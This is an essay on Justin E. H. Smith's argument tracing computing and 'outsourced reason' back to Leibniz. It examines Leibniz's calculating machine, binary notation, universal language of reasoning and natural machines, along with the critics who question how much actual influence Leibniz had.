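# Justin E. H. Smith on Leibniz and the Origins of Computing and Artificial Reasoning

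## Smith's historical argument: what links Leibniz to the computer

Justin E. H. Smith, who now publishes as Justin Smith-Ruiu, is an American historian of philosophy and science and a professor at the University of Paris. He wrote his dissertation on the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) and specializes in the overlap between philosophy and the life sciences in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. *Divine Machines* (2011) is a study of Leibniz's ideas about living bodies, but it is relevant to the history of computing because Leibniz distinguished living machines from built ones.

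Smith sets out his main views on computing in *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is* (2022), a short book for general readers. In it he traces the hopes people placed in the internet, and in machines that would reason for them, back to Leibniz in the 1670s. The book began as a polemical essay, "It's All Over", which Smith published in the magazine *The Point* in January 2019.

Leibniz served the court of Hanover as historian and legal adviser, invented the calculus independently of Isaac Newton, and left a huge number of unpublished notes. Smith's argument refers to several of his projects. Leibniz designed a geared calculating machine for the four operations of arithmetic. He worked out binary arithmetic, which needs only the digits 0 and 1. His combinatorial art was a method of generating complex concepts by listing combinations of simple ones. He also planned a *characteristica universalis*,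 an artificial language in which each sign would show the make-up of the concept it stands for, and a *calculus ratiocinator*, the rules for manipulating those signs to draw conclusions. He expected that once both existed, two quarrelling philosophers could sit down with their pens and say *Calculemus* ("let us calculate").

### The method

Smith (2023), in *Internet no es lo que pensamos*, the Spanish edition of the 2022 book, concedes in the introduction that some readers will find it odd for a philosophy of the internet to deal mostly with writers who died several centuries ago. He replies that this is his method. He takes the idea of genealogy, which explains what a thing is by tracing how it came to be, from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. He also borrows the term "historical ontology" from the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, for inquiry that treats history as indispensable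 to saying what exists, or what some particular thing is.

His example is cinema. Anyone who wants to say what cinema essentially is must spend considerable time on nineteenth-century shadow plays and the narrative techniques of novelists such as Balzac and Flaubert. In *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is*, an interview with Crockett (2022) that shares the book's title, Smith also included Impressionist painting. On this view, the historian's job is to find the existing practices that later came together in the new thing.

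Smith disagrees with Foucault about what such a history reveals. Foucault thought that each age has its own "episteme", a framework that determines what can count as knowledge, and that sharp breaks separate one from the next. Smith doubts this, at least for technology. He argues that devices change in size, speed and organization over a decade or a century, but that what they are and how they shape our world have stayed substantially the same throughout human history. He calls this a "perennialist genealogy", and also a sort of Foucault in reverse. The sociologist David Beer, in *The Internet Is Only What You Think It Is*, quotes him describing smartphones as "concretions of a certain kind of natural activity", one that people have always engaged in. Joshua Judd Porter, in *The Internet Is a Crime Against Humanity*, contrasts Smith with the media theorists Friedrich Kittler and Paul Virilio,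 who think that devices form the people who use them.

Smith does add a qualification, which will matter later: the present age faces difficulties that are truly new.

### The thread

Smith claims less for Leibniz than people often do. He argues that computers have no founder, because every supposed founder was responding to someone earlier, though he admits it is tempting to give Leibniz the title, perhaps together with the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, who built a calculating machine before him. Leibniz looked back to Ramon Llull, a Majorcan polymath who designed a paper machine of concentric discs early in the fourteenth century. The discs had symbols around their edges for the attributes of substances, and the user turned them in the hope of running through every possible combination. Llull in turn drew on Aristotle and on the Jewish and Islamic mystics of Muslim Spain.

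So Leibniz is "not the proper beginning of anything". What happens with him, in the English wording that the blogger marco, in *The Internet is not what you think it is*, copied out, is "the weaving together of several ideas into a filament", one thick enough to serve as a guiding thread through modern history up to the present. Smith's introduction lists these ideas:

- People can formalize natural language.
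- Machines can process a formal language.
- People can therefore hand some of their reasoning to machines and let them make certain decisions. Smith calls this the outsourcing of reason.
- All things are connected, so that a change in one can bring about an instant change in all the others, at any distance.
- People should work together on a public compendium of all knowledge, for the benefit of humanity.
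- Knowledge grows through individuals who work within a far larger network of like-minded people.
- Joint work, with help from machines, can make reason the governing principle of society and so bring an age of enlightenment and lasting peace.

The strands of Smith's argument differ in kind. Formal language, its processing by machine and the outsourcing of reason concern computing. Universal connection is a doctrine of Leibniz's metaphysics, in which every simple substance mirrors the whole universe, and Smith needs it to link Leibniz to the internet more than to the computer. The compendium and the network of scholars are ideals about how learned people should cooperate. The lasting peace is a political hope that Smith thinks has failed. Evidence for one strand does little to support the others, and a reader could easily accept that Leibniz prefigured Wikipedia while doubting that he has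 much to do with the microprocessor.

Smith's argument about computing combines two of Leibniz's inventions, the calculating machine and binary notation. The machine handled only numbers, but binary digits can encode any information, so a similar machine fed with encoded concepts could do what Smith, talking to Crockett, called "concept crunching". In the introduction he writes that Leibniz was well aware of this possibility. In the interview he is a little more careful and says only that such a machine could "potentially" have done it. He then credits the "first real successful innovations" in that direction to the nineteenth-century English mathematicians Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace.

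### Resemblance and transmission

A historian who offers a genealogy of this sort may be making any of three claims. The first is that the older thing resembles the newer one in some notable respect. The second is that somebody read the earlier text or saw the earlier machine and made use of it. The third is that old and new are the same kind of thing, whether or not anybody passed anything on. Smith's cinema example mixes these claims. A shadow play resembles a film because both throw moving pictures on a screen, but Flaubert's novels matter to cinema mainly if film-makers learned from novelists how to tell a story. The word "thread" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean a connection that runs from Leibniz to the present, or a guide the historian uses to find a way through the material.

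The resemblance is real, and in logic it is close. Louis Couturat, the French scholar who later edited Leibniz's logical manuscripts, claimed in 1901 that Leibniz already had all the principles of the algebra of logic that George Boole and Ernst Schröder developed in the nineteenth century, and that he was ahead of them on some points. Leibniz also knew the law that Boole regarded as his main innovation, A = AA. If A stands for the white things, and writing two letters together picks out the things that fit both, then AA picks out the things that are white and white, which are just the white things. In ordinary arithmetic, x² = x holds only for 0 and 1, which hints at why an algebra with this law suits circuits with two states.

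Boole could have drawn on Leibniz's logic, since a diligent reader could have known its essentials from 1840. Leibniz drafted several versions of a logical calculus, some apparently for publication, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* he published none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Influence on 19th Century Logic* dates the stages in which his logical writings appeared. In 1765 Rudolf Erich Raspe printed the *New Essays*, Leibniz's long reply to John Locke, with two short pieces relevant to logic. Johann Eduard Erdmann's edition of 1839–40 contained the first fragments with worked calculi, including one with two operations, "gathering together" (+) and "taking away" (–). Most of the rest came out only in 1903, when Couturat published papers from the library in Hanover, including the essay that the modern specialist Wolfgang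 Lenzen regards as Leibniz's mature logic.

Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847 and again, at length, in *The Laws of Thought* in 1854. His first biographer, Robert Harley, reported that he learned of Leibniz's anticipations more than a year after the second book, when the scholar Robert Leslie Ellis pointed them out. Boole was delighted, and his widow wrote that he felt "as if Leibnitz had come and shaken hands with him across the centuries". The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons, who took up Boole's work in Manchester, also missed Erdmann's edition of Leibniz's works, because his college library had only an older one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that Leibniz had no initial influence on the rise of modern logic, because the new systems were largely in place before their makers recognized him as a forerunner.

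This is a serious gap in the historical argument, because Boole's algebra is the part of this logic that was built into computer hardware. Claude Shannon applied it to electrical switching systems in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Another channel, however, ran through Germany. In 1856 the philosopher Adolf Trendelenburg, drawing on Erdmann's edition, gave a lecture in Berlin on Leibniz's plan for a universal language of signs. He admired the proposed language but distrusted the idea of reasoning by calculation. Schröder and Gottlob Frege, the German founder of a rival style of mathematical logic, both later referred to the lecture. Frege named Leibniz's project in the preface to his *Begriffsschrift* (1879), a formula language for pure thought. When Schröder objected that it was merely a *calculus ratiocinator*, Frege answered that he had meant it to express contents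 as well, as Leibniz's language would have done. So by 1879 Leibniz's programme was present in the new logic as a subject of dispute. This was some transmission, though of ambition more than technique, and it came after Boole.

The best testimony for Smith's argument comes from the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose 1948 book *Cybernetics* named the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener wrote that if he had to choose a "patron saint for cybernetics", it would be Leibniz. He saw in the *calculus ratiocinator* "the germs of the *machina ratiocinatrix*, the reasoning machine", and was not surprised that the same intellectual impulse had produced both mathematical logic and the mechanization of thought. Wiener had studied under Bertrand Russell, who wrote a book on Leibniz, which connected him directly to the Leibniz revival of around 1900. Because Wiener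 was choosing a predecessor in retrospect, his statement is rather weak evidence that Leibniz helped bring about the computer age, though it is good evidence that a founder of that age recognized himself in Leibniz. Wiener also says that modern symbolic logic descends from Leibniz, which is wrong in Boole's case.

The history of the machines also weakens the link from Leibniz to the computer. Florin-Stefan Morar (2014), in *Reinventing machines*, argues that Leibniz never finished his calculator, that it did not fully work, and that its internal structure remained unknown. When it re-emerged in 1879, German writers recast it as the origin of all later calculating machines built around a stepped drum, to defend Leibniz's priority over a Frenchman, Thomas de Colmar. People therefore created part of the link between Leibniz and later calculators in the late nineteenth century, for patriotic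 reasons.

Australian Book Review's *Hope in affliction* describes the chapter on computing in Smith's book as running from the Brazen Head, a talking head that legend credited to the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, through Leibniz to Babbage and Lovelace. A well-attested chain of influence connects Joseph Marie Jacquard to Babbage and Lovelace, but it does not include Leibniz. Jacquard's loom of the early 1800s used punched cards to control the patterns it wove. In the 1830s Babbage began to adapt the cards for his Analytical Engine, a design for a general-purpose calculating machine, and in 1843 Lovelace published notes on the engine in which she foresaw uses well beyond those Babbage intended.

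The same decade offers an example of similarity with almost no line of influence. In 1832 Semyon Korsakov, an official in the statistics department of a Russian ministry, announced several "machines for the comparison of ideas", which searched for information stored as perforations in cards or boards. His aim of enhancing natural intelligence by mechanical means was very Leibnizian. The Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg turned him down, and his machines were largely forgotten until after the Second World War. He belongs in any history of what people have hoped to do with machines, but it is hard to give him a place in a history of how computers came to exist.

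### The long view and its critics

None of this refutes the perennialist part of Smith's argument, since two things can share a nature without any transmission between them. But Smith still needs a reason to think that the likeness lies in the things themselves. *Welcome to the Internet*, a review in Law & Liberty, explains the difficulty using David Hume, who held that the mind passes by habit from one idea to another that resembles it. Smith thinks that when people keep returning to the same metaphor (webs, threads, weaving), they are noticing a real structure in nature, whereas Hume would attribute the repetition to mental habit. Smith compares this to the Fibonacci sequence, which appears in both snails and galaxies. He writes that it is true and worth saying that they share this structure, although nothing else follows about either. That seems right, but it weakens his argument, because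 the analogy between a seventeenth-century calculator and a data centre then can't explain what a data centre is.

In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Porter raises a related worry about Smith's examples from biology. Whales click with valves in their own bodies and spiders spin with their own spinnerets, but people tweet with phones. Technology, in Porter's view, is "from us but not of us", and a history that treats it as one more natural activity leaves out what makes it different.

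Beer is more sympathetic but finds a tension within the book. Smith says that things have stayed much the same, then describes novelties that could hardly have existed before, such as the passage of nearly all of life through a single device. Beer asks how solid the underlying continuity is if so much can change on top of it. Michael Eby (2022), in *The Sophist Network*, a hostile review in *The Nation*, presses the same point much harder. He complains that Smith stretches the word "network" to cover any communication or any cause and effect, presents the standard history of Jacquard, Babbage and Lovelace as a discovery, and takes a long view that doesn't explain causes. The last charge is the most serious, because something that has been constant for centuries cannot explain why things went wrong around 2011, the year in which Smith says the old hope began to die.

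Eby is less fair about the dates, saying that Smith gives the Leibnizian dream "precise birth and death dates" of 1678 and 2011. The introduction gives both years as approximate, and in the interview Smith dates the dream from the mid-1670s to the mid-2010s. He uses the dates loosely, as an essayist would, and little depends on them.

Smith had in effect answered the charge about causes some months earlier, in the interview with Crockett. His explanation of why social media are so bad was "just basic economics," not Leibniz: companies earn more the longer they hold people's attention. The long history matters, in his view, because learning how "freely reflecting human minds" first conceived these technologies lets people return to a position from which they can judge them and refuse them control over their lives. Smith wasn't sure this would convince everyone. He also admitted that he sometimes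 worries about exaggerating Leibniz's significance, though he did not think he was doing so here.

This is a reasonable defence of reading old books, and a resemblance between Leibniz's ideas and modern computing is often enough to support it. Leibniz's reasons for wanting a reasoning machine are worth knowing even if no engineer ever read them. But as Smith words it, the argument needs more than a resemblance. If the point is to recover the circumstances in which people first conceived the technology we now have, it matters who those people were, and Boole worked out his algebra without having read Leibniz's logic.

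## Leibniz's calculating machine, binary numbers and language of reasoning

Leibniz might have worked out the idea of a computer even if few later engineers read him, and Smith thinks Leibniz came close. Smith bases this view on four inventions that Leibniz developed at different times and for different purposes.

### The calculating machine

Pascal's calculator of the 1640s could add and subtract. In *Leibniz on Binary*, Lloyd Strickland and Harry Lewis (2022) recount that Leibniz wanted a machine that could also multiply and divide, and in his first plans, of 1670, even extract roots. Multiplication is repeated addition, but on a machine like Pascal's the user would have to re-enter the same number for each addition. *Gottfried Leibniz*, on the website My Time Machines, explains that Leibniz therefore needed a new mechanism that let the user set the number once and then repeat a simple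 movement, such as turning a handle.

His solution was the stepped drum, a cylinder with nine teeth of different lengths. A gearwheel slides along an axle next to the drum. If the user sets the digit 3, the wheel stops where only three of the teeth reach it, so a full turn of the drum moves the wheel by three places. Each digit of the number has its own drum, and one turn of the handle drives them all, adding the whole number to the total. The drums sit on a carriage. When the user slides it one place to the left, each digit acts on the next higher dial, so each turn adds ten times as much.

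Stephen Wolfram, in *Dropping In on Gottfried Leibniz*, describes the papers he saw in the Hanover archive, including parts of a manual with 365 × 24 as the worked example. The user sets 365 and turns the handle four times to get 1,460, then shifts the carriage one place and turns the handle twice more, adding 3,650 each time. The total is 8,760, the number of hours in a year, reached in six turns instead of twenty-four.

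The calculator's main problem was carrying. When a dial passes from 9 to 0, it has to push the next dial on by one, so adding 1 to 999 sends a carry through the whole row. Moving many wheels at once was mechanically hard, and Wolfram notes that Babbage's machines had the same problem nearly two hundred years later. Leibniz kept adjusting his calculator for more than forty years, and Wolfram estimates that this cost over a million dollars in today's money.

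Smith told Crockett that Leibniz had a "working prototype" by the mid-1670s, which is generous. The machine that Leibniz showed to the Royal Society in London in 1673 was by all accounts imperfect. In July 1674 he reported that he had completed it. In April 1695 he reported that he had finally had it completed, and he was still sending out instructions for repairs in the last year of his life. Julia Weckend (2026), in *Leibniz and the Mechanization of Thought*, calls such announcements a ruse, because Leibniz thought investors would rather buy 200 finished machines than pay for research. Strickland and Lewis, like Morar, doubt that the machine ever worked reliably. The engineer Arthur Burkhardt tried to get the surviving example working after 1879, failed, and concluded that it probably never had worked. Twentieth-century engineers did build working replicas, with some technical licence,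 so the design was basically sound.

None of this affects Smith's main point about the calculator, which is that Leibniz wanted it because, in Smith's paraphrase, rational spirits made in God's image shouldn't waste their time on long division.

### Binary arithmetic

In binary notation each place is worth twice the place to its right, so 101 means one 4, no 2s and one 1, which is 5, and 110 is 6. Adding them starts from the right, where 1 and 0 make 1. Then 0 and 1 make 1, and 1 and 1 make 10, so the answer is 1011, or 8 + 2 + 1 = 11. Multiplication is even easier because there are no tables to learn. To convert an ordinary number to binary, Leibniz halved it repeatedly and noted each time whether the remainder was 1 or 0. This method turns 365 into 101101101.

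Strickland, in *Leibniz on Number Systems*, dates Leibniz's invention of binary notation most probably to 1677 or early 1678, slightly later than Smith's "mid-1670s". A manuscript from October 1674 contains some binary sums, but they are in a different ink, and Leibniz probably added them later. Two others had devised binary notation before him, the English mathematician Thomas Hariot around 1600 and the Spaniard Juan Caramuel y Lobkowitz in 1670. Strickland suggests, cautiously, that Leibniz began to use the notation as an aid in his work on prime and perfect numbers. Numbers one less than a power of 2 play a large part in that work, and in binary they are written as rows of ones (7 is 111 and 31 is 11111).

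Leibniz's hopes for binary were mostly mathematical and theological. He saw in the 1 and the 0 an image of God creating all things from nothing. In a letter of 28 July 1704 to Joachim Bouvet, a Jesuit missionary in Peking, he wrote that binary would bring the science of numbers closer to perfection than any other method. For everyday calculation, he thought base 16 would be better. He wrote more than a hundred manuscripts on binary but published only one paper on it, in 1705.

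The machine Leibniz had built was decimal, but in 1679 he sketched two binary ones. One was a variant of the existing calculator, with four-toothed drums. Users would have entered numbers in decimal and read the answer in binary, and Leibniz thought conversion between the two was the greatest difficulty. The other appears in "De Progressione Dyadica" ("On the Binary Progression"), a manuscript he dated 15 March 1679. Yves Serra's *Le manuscrit « De Progressione Dyadica » de Leibniz* (2010) reconstructs how it would multiply. A box full of balls has a row of holes in its underside, open for 1 and closed for 0, and sits above a set of channels, one for each binary place. To multiply 3 by 3, or 11 by 11 in binary, the user opens two neighbouring holes and lets a ball fall through each, into the channels for 1 and 2. He then shifts the box one place to the left and repeats the step, so that balls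 fall into the channels for 2 and 4. Whenever a channel holds two balls, one drops out of the machine and the other moves into the next channel on the left. This happens first in the 2s channel and then in the 4s channel, and the remaining balls represent 1001, which is 9.

Leibniz did not explain how the balls would move from channel to channel, and he left the machine out of his published paper. The manuscript stayed in the Hanover library until 1966, when Siemens published a facsimile, so this design cannot have influenced the makers of the first computers. But Strickland writes that, of the three seventeenth-century inventors of binary notation, only Leibniz influenced its later development and its adoption by early computer engineers. Weckend, however, says that Leibniz's ideas "never directly influenced where we are today". That claim fits the machine designs and most of the logic better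 than the published arithmetic.

### The combinatorial art

Smith thinks Leibniz got the idea of a machine for concepts partly from an old tradition of such devices, real and imaginary. The most important to Leibniz was Llull's. Jonathan Gray (2016), in *"Let us Calculate!" Leibniz, Llull, and the Computational Imagination*, explains that Llull wanted a tool for converting people to Christianity by argument. Llull gave a letter to each of nine attributes, including goodness, greatness, eternity, power and wisdom. Nine letters form 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs, and turning the device's paper wheels brings up one after another. Each combination prompts a question, such as whether goodness can be great without concordance, which belongs to another set of nine principles.

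The wheels don't answer the question. For that Llull supplied definitions and rules, and the user had to do the arguing.

Leibniz took up Llull's method in his *Dissertatio de arte combinatoria* of 1666, when he was twenty. Aristotle's way of dividing up concepts had fascinated Leibniz since his early teens, according to the logician Martin Davis. Leibniz disliked Llull's list of attributes, which he had no reason to think were basic, but he kept the plan. It was to analyse every concept until only simple ones remained, give each a sign, and then combine the signs to recover the known concepts and discover new ones. Leibniz called the set of simple concepts an alphabet of human thought.

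The number of combinations grows quickly. Llull's nine letters give 2⁹ − 1 = 511 combinations of one or more letters, and thirty letters give more than a billion. A list of combinations also doesn't show which are true or useful. Jonathan Swift made fun of this in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), where pupils crank a frame full of words and then search the result for anything that sounds like part of a sentence. Leibniz needed a way to test combinations as well as generate them, and he tried to build a test into his language of reasoning.

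### A language to calculate in

In one draft, from 1678, Leibniz numbered the simple ideas and made the numbers pronounceable. Umberto Eco describes the system in *From Leibniz to the Encyclopédie*. Consonants stand for the digits and vowels for the units, tens, hundreds and so on, so 81,374 becomes "mubodilefa". Such a language can name concepts, but nobody can reason in it merely by looking at the words.

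The scheme of April 1679 was much better, because it used arithmetic to show what each concept contains. Every simple concept gets a prime number, and a compound concept gets the product of its parts. If animal is 2 and rational is 3, then human, traditionally defined as a rational animal, is 6. "Every human is an animal" is true because 2 divides 6 without remainder. The planned *characteristica universalis* would supply the numbers, and the *calculus ratiocinator* would supply the division rule. The rule also handles inference, and a person who had forgotten what the numbers meant could still check the result. If Greek is 30, then 6 divides 30 and 2 divides 6, so 2 must divide 30, which means that every Greek is an animal.

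Negative statements caused difficulty. "Some humans are stones" should be true if something could be added to the concept of a human to make it contain the concept of a stone. But with single numbers, one can always multiply the number for human by the number for stone, so the statement is always true and "no human is a stone" is always false. Leibniz therefore gave every concept two numbers, a positive one for what it contains and a negative one for what it excludes. Suppose human is +6 and −5, and stone is +5 and −7. Human's negative number and stone's positive number share the factor 5, so no human is a stone. This method works for Aristotle's syllogisms but not for statements about relations, such as "every number is smaller than some other number", which most of mathematics needs.

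A worse problem was that nobody had a list of the simple concepts. Eco writes in *The Problem of the Primitives* that Leibniz long wondered how best to provide one. Without it, the arithmetic can only return what its author put in. For example, 2 divides 6 because Leibniz already believed that humans are animals and picked the numbers to match, or, as Eco says, "tailored" them to concepts that already had a content. The numbers also grow quickly. A concept made up of the first twenty simple concepts would need a 27-digit number.

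Leibniz never gave up on the language, though he didn't finish it. In a 1714 letter quoted by Gray, he wrote that he would still hope to reduce all truths of reason to a kind of calculus if he were younger or less distracted, or had talented young men to help him.

Leibniz's most famous statement of the hope is the "let us calculate" passage, which Smith places in the 1670s. Simon Dumas Primbault, in *An Ink–and–Paper Automaton*, dates the manuscript to around 1688, and Gray quotes another version, also later than 1679, in which the disputants calculate "to see who is right". Smith's date seems about ten years too early for the wording, but it is right for the idea, because Leibniz set out the same programme in 1677 in a short essay, "La vraie méthode" ("The True Method").

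*The True Method* (2026), a post on the computer-science blog Computational Complexity, gives extracts from that essay in an English translation that one reader of the blog found rather free. In the extracts, Leibniz says that people would manipulate symbols to conduct every investigation that depends on reasoning. He accepts that some experience must come first, and says the method would then show everything that follows from it and which experiments were still worth doing. In politics and medicine, where the facts are often too few for certainty, the method could still determine what is most probable, and he adds that reason can do no more than this. This concession is important because most real disputes are of this sort. But Leibniz gives no rule in the extracts for working out the probabilities, and checking whether one number divides another gives only a yes or a no.

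### Did Leibniz combine the machine and the language?

Smith's step from number crunching to "concept crunching" depends on the claim that binary can encode any proposition. The claim is true, but the idea is not really Leibniz's. In 1623 Francis Bacon published a cipher that wrote every letter of the alphabet with two signs, *aaaaa* for A, *aaaab* for B and so on, and he saw that bells or torches could transmit it. Leibniz knew Bacon's work but, according to Strickland, never mentioned it in connection with binary, which for him was a way of writing numbers.

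Encoding is also the easy part. Anyone can turn the words "cat" and "dog" into binary strings and add them, but we would learn nothing about cats or dogs from the sum. The operations a machine performs on the code have to correspond to steps of reasoning, as they do in the scheme of 1679, and binary notation alone doesn't ensure that. Smith's inference doesn't need binary at all, because the scheme uses ordinary numbers. A decimal calculator that could divide could also check whether 2 goes into 6, so if Leibniz had wanted to mechanize his logic, he could have started with the machine he already had.

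Leibniz connected these projects in pairs, but he seems never to have combined machine, binary and concepts in one design. He combined binary with machinery in the two sketches of 1679, both of which only do arithmetic. He also connected binary with the universal language. A manuscript on constructing such a language, tentatively dated February 1678, mentions the binary progression, as does an essay on the "great art of thinking" from about 1679. In that essay, Eco reports, Leibniz hopes to find a few thoughts from which all others can follow, as all numbers follow from a few digits. He is comparing thoughts to numbers and does not propose a code for thoughts. Dumas Primbault concludes that Leibniz's automation of reasoning "developed on paper, not in cogs".

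Leibniz came surprisingly close in other ways. *Overview of De Progressione Dyadica (1679)*, from the online archive EMAN, describes the algebra in the March 1679 manuscript, whose letters can stand only for 0 or 1. Boole's law x² = x holds in ordinary arithmetic only under this restriction. Leibniz used the algebra to study the squares of numbers but did not apply it to logic. Wolfram went to the Leibniz archive half hoping to find an early version of universal computation, but left thinking that Leibniz had missed it. Leibniz had encoded attributes as numbers but never operations, so he had no way to store instructions and no notion of one machine that could carry out any procedure.

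Smith told Crockett that two empires on the brink of war could "just input their positions, and the machine will tell you who is right." In Leibniz's "let us calculate" passage, however, the philosophers themselves, not a machine, do the calculating, using pens and abacuses. Smith is more careful in the book, where he takes the abacus to stand for any tool that helps with the formal language and allows that pen and paper would do.

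Weckend's reading is easier to defend. She agrees with Smith that Leibniz had many of the theoretical prerequisites of a reasoning machine, including binary. But her argument depends on rules that work whatever the symbols mean. From "I am in a room" and "this room is in a house" it follows that I am in a house, and anyone can draw this conclusion from the form of the sentences alone. If reasoning can proceed in this way, a machine could in principle do it, and she presents the building of such machines as a future possibility. She credits Leibniz with showing how mechanical reasoning was possible, whereas Smith claims that Leibniz foresaw the device, which requires Smith to supply the final inference himself.

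### What the results of 1936 rule out

Leibniz expected his method to settle every question that the available information could settle. No mechanical procedure can do this even for pure logic. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a method that would determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given statement in the modern logic of "all", "some", "not" and relations is logically valid. In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing independently proved that no such method exists, which means that this logic is undecidable.

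The usual textbook argument starts with a simpler question, whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose some program D always answered this correctly. Then one could write a second program that runs D on the second program's own code and does the opposite of D's answer. It would run forever if D's answer was that it stops, and stop if D's answer was that it doesn't. D's answer would therefore be wrong, so no such D can exist. Logical formulas can describe how any program runs, step by step, so a method that decided every question of logic would also decide whether programs stop, which is impossible.

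This rules out "let us calculate" as a guarantee for every dispute, but it leaves much of the programme intact. A machine can still check a finished proof. If a conclusion follows from its premises, a search through all possible proofs will eventually find one, though the search may never end if the conclusion doesn't follow. Simpler systems, including Aristotle's syllogisms and the divisibility test of 1679, remain decidable. Turing's paper also described a universal machine, which can carry out any procedure that some machine can, so it made Leibniz's hope exact for the first time as well as showing its limit.

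Time is a separate obstacle. In "La vraie méthode" Leibniz remarks that everyone can judge a proof but not everyone can discover one. Computational Complexity describes this as an early intuition of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the answer is no, some questions that calculation can settle in principle will take too long to be useful. Calculation also can't settle a dispute between two empires that disagree about the facts, because it shows only what follows from the premises they put in.

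## Living machines, built machines and thinking

Leibniz wanted machines to take over calculation, but he did not believe that calculating machines think. His reasons come partly from his account of living bodies, which Smith studied in *Divine Machines*, and partly from his account of perception, which Smith uses in his 2022 book to argue against the view that minds and computers are the same sort of thing.

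### Natural machines

In *Divine Machines*, Smith argues that many of Leibniz's central doctrines are closely connected to the life sciences of his time, which Smith takes to include medicine, alchemy and the study of fossils. The most relevant idea here is the natural machine, Leibniz's term for a living body. An animal's body takes in food, turns it into motion and produces other bodies like itself, and Leibniz readily called it a machine. It is unusual in that its parts are machines too, and so are the parts of those parts, without end.

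In the *Monadology* (1714), a short summary of his philosophy, Leibniz illustrates the contrast between living and built machines with a brass cogwheel. The wheel and each of its teeth have a use in the machine, but if someone breaks up a tooth, the fragments are just brass and don't show what the wheel was for. The same is true of every wheel in Leibniz's own calculator. In a living body, he thought, nobody would ever reach parts that have no use. Smith told Richard Marshall, in *Leibniz reflecting on your plight as a being-toward-death or whatever*, that living bodies are for Leibniz "mechanical to infinity", whereas a clock that has lost a gear or two is a pile of metal. Leibniz even reversed the meaning of the word "organic". A few years before him, the English philosopher Anne Conway had applied the word to clocks, writing that a horse is not "a mere organickal body like a clock".

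Leibniz turned to infinity because he disliked the other explanations of life. René Descartes held that animals and clocks are the same kind of machine, differing only in that animals have parts too small to see. For Descartes, it is as natural for a clock to tell the time as for a tree to bear fruit. Leibniz thought this view undervalued living things, which have ends of their own. The Cambridge philosopher Ralph Cudworth explained life by immaterial principles. The German physician Georg Ernst Stahl thought that the soul preserves the structure of the body, and Leibniz joked that this gave the soul the job that salt does in a ham.

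In *Divine Machines*, a 2012 review that shares the book's title, the Harvard philosopher Jeffrey McDonough explains Leibniz's alternative. For Leibniz, every change in a living body, miracles aside, has a mechanical cause. The body also has a soul, or something like one, but the soul never pushes anything. A horse therefore differs from a clock in how its body is organized, and Leibniz needs no special life force to explain what the horse does.

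When Leibniz called an animal a machine, he did not mean that it was stiff or lifeless. Jessica Riskin (2014), in *The Early Modern Machine*, a review essay that covers Smith's book, warns that people who grew up with Google easily imagine all earlier machines as clunky, stupid or rigid. She refers to a passage in the *New Essays* where Leibniz remarks that the German word for the balance of a clock is *Unruhe*, "unrest", and that our bodies are likewise never perfectly at ease.

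### Microscopes

Smith argues in *Divine Machines* that microscopy inspired Leibniz's doctrine of machines within machines "from the very beginning". He shows that reports of "minute invisible insects" go back to 1647, well before Leibniz's first philosophical writings in the 1660s. Leibniz followed the microscopists closely but hardly experimented himself. Smith told Marshall that, as far as he could find out, frying an egg was the only experiment in natural philosophy that Leibniz performed himself. Microscopes also made creatures living inside other creatures seem common and often harmless, where earlier generations had seen them as harmful parasites. This made it easier to imagine an animal composed of other living things.

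McDonough concludes, for three reasons, that microscopes gave Leibniz welcome extra support for his doctrine that every animal consists entirely of smaller ones, but were probably not his main inspiration. First, Leibniz wrote, in a passage that Smith cites, that people could have predicted microscopic animals before anyone saw them, just as Democritus foresaw that the Milky Way contains stars too faint to see. Second, Leibniz had an argument for the doctrine that didn't rely on biology. He thought that space is completely full, so nothing can move unless matter is everywhere divided without end, and his metaphysics required every part of matter to consist of living unities. It follows that every part of matter contains infinitely many of them. Third, no microscope could have established the doctrine, because finding tiny animals in unexpected places doesn't show that all animals are made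 entirely of smaller ones.

These objections bear more on Leibniz's reasons for the idea than on where he got it. He could have taken it from microscopy and later looked for a proof that didn't mention microscopes, and he made his remark about Democritus with hindsight. But Smith has since largely come to agree with McDonough. In a later review of *Living Mirrors*, a book by the Leibniz scholar Ohad Nachtomy, Smith writes that Leibniz's conviction was *a priori*, or not based on observation, and that in Leibniz's own view the microscopists taught him nothing he didn't already believe. Smith also withdraws his earlier suggestion that infinity was a "fudge factor", a word that filled a gap in the explanation as "fermentation" had for Descartes. Nachtomy persuaded him that the idea grew out of Leibniz's mathematics, particularly his work in Paris between 1672 and 1676. If so, Leibniz's idea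 of the natural machine has its origins in the same few years as his calculating machine.

McDonough makes a similar complaint about Smith's account of the origin of pre-established harmony, Leibniz's doctrine that mind and body stay coordinated without acting on each other. Smith traces the doctrine to a parallel Leibniz saw between medicine and theology, but the evidence is largely that Leibniz wanted doctors to be organized like the clergy. As with Boole, the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

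### Is the distinction coherent?

Nachtomy (2011), in *Leibniz on Artificial and Natural Machines*, asks whether Leibniz can distinguish a natural machine, such as a horse, from an artificial one, such as a clock. Leibniz thought that living things fill all matter, including brass, so on his account a brass cogwheel is a heap of infinitely many natural machines and has no fewer organs than a horse. Infinity also doesn't explain why a horse is one thing. Leibniz wrote that "an infinity of things is not one whole", and he rejected infinite number as contradictory, yet he wanted a natural machine to be both endlessly complex and a true unity.

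Nachtomy's solution is to look at the machine's structure instead of counting its parts. In a 1706 letter to the Jesuit Bartholomew Des Bosses, Leibniz describes drawing the three largest equal circles that fit inside another circle, then three more inside each new circle and each gap, and so on for ever. A single short rule produces the entire figure, but following it never produces an infinitely small circle. Nachtomy compares this to a fractal, a shape whose parts repeat the structure of the whole. A natural machine is like one such figure, while a cogwheel is like a collection of them that no rule generates.

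He also offers a reading based on function. Every part of a liver, however small, does something for the animal, whereas the parts of a bicycle stop having functions somewhere below the level of the cog's teeth. Nachtomy thinks the two readings are compatible, because the rule that generates an animal's structure also expresses its purpose. Smith agrees, and wonders why anyone would separate them.

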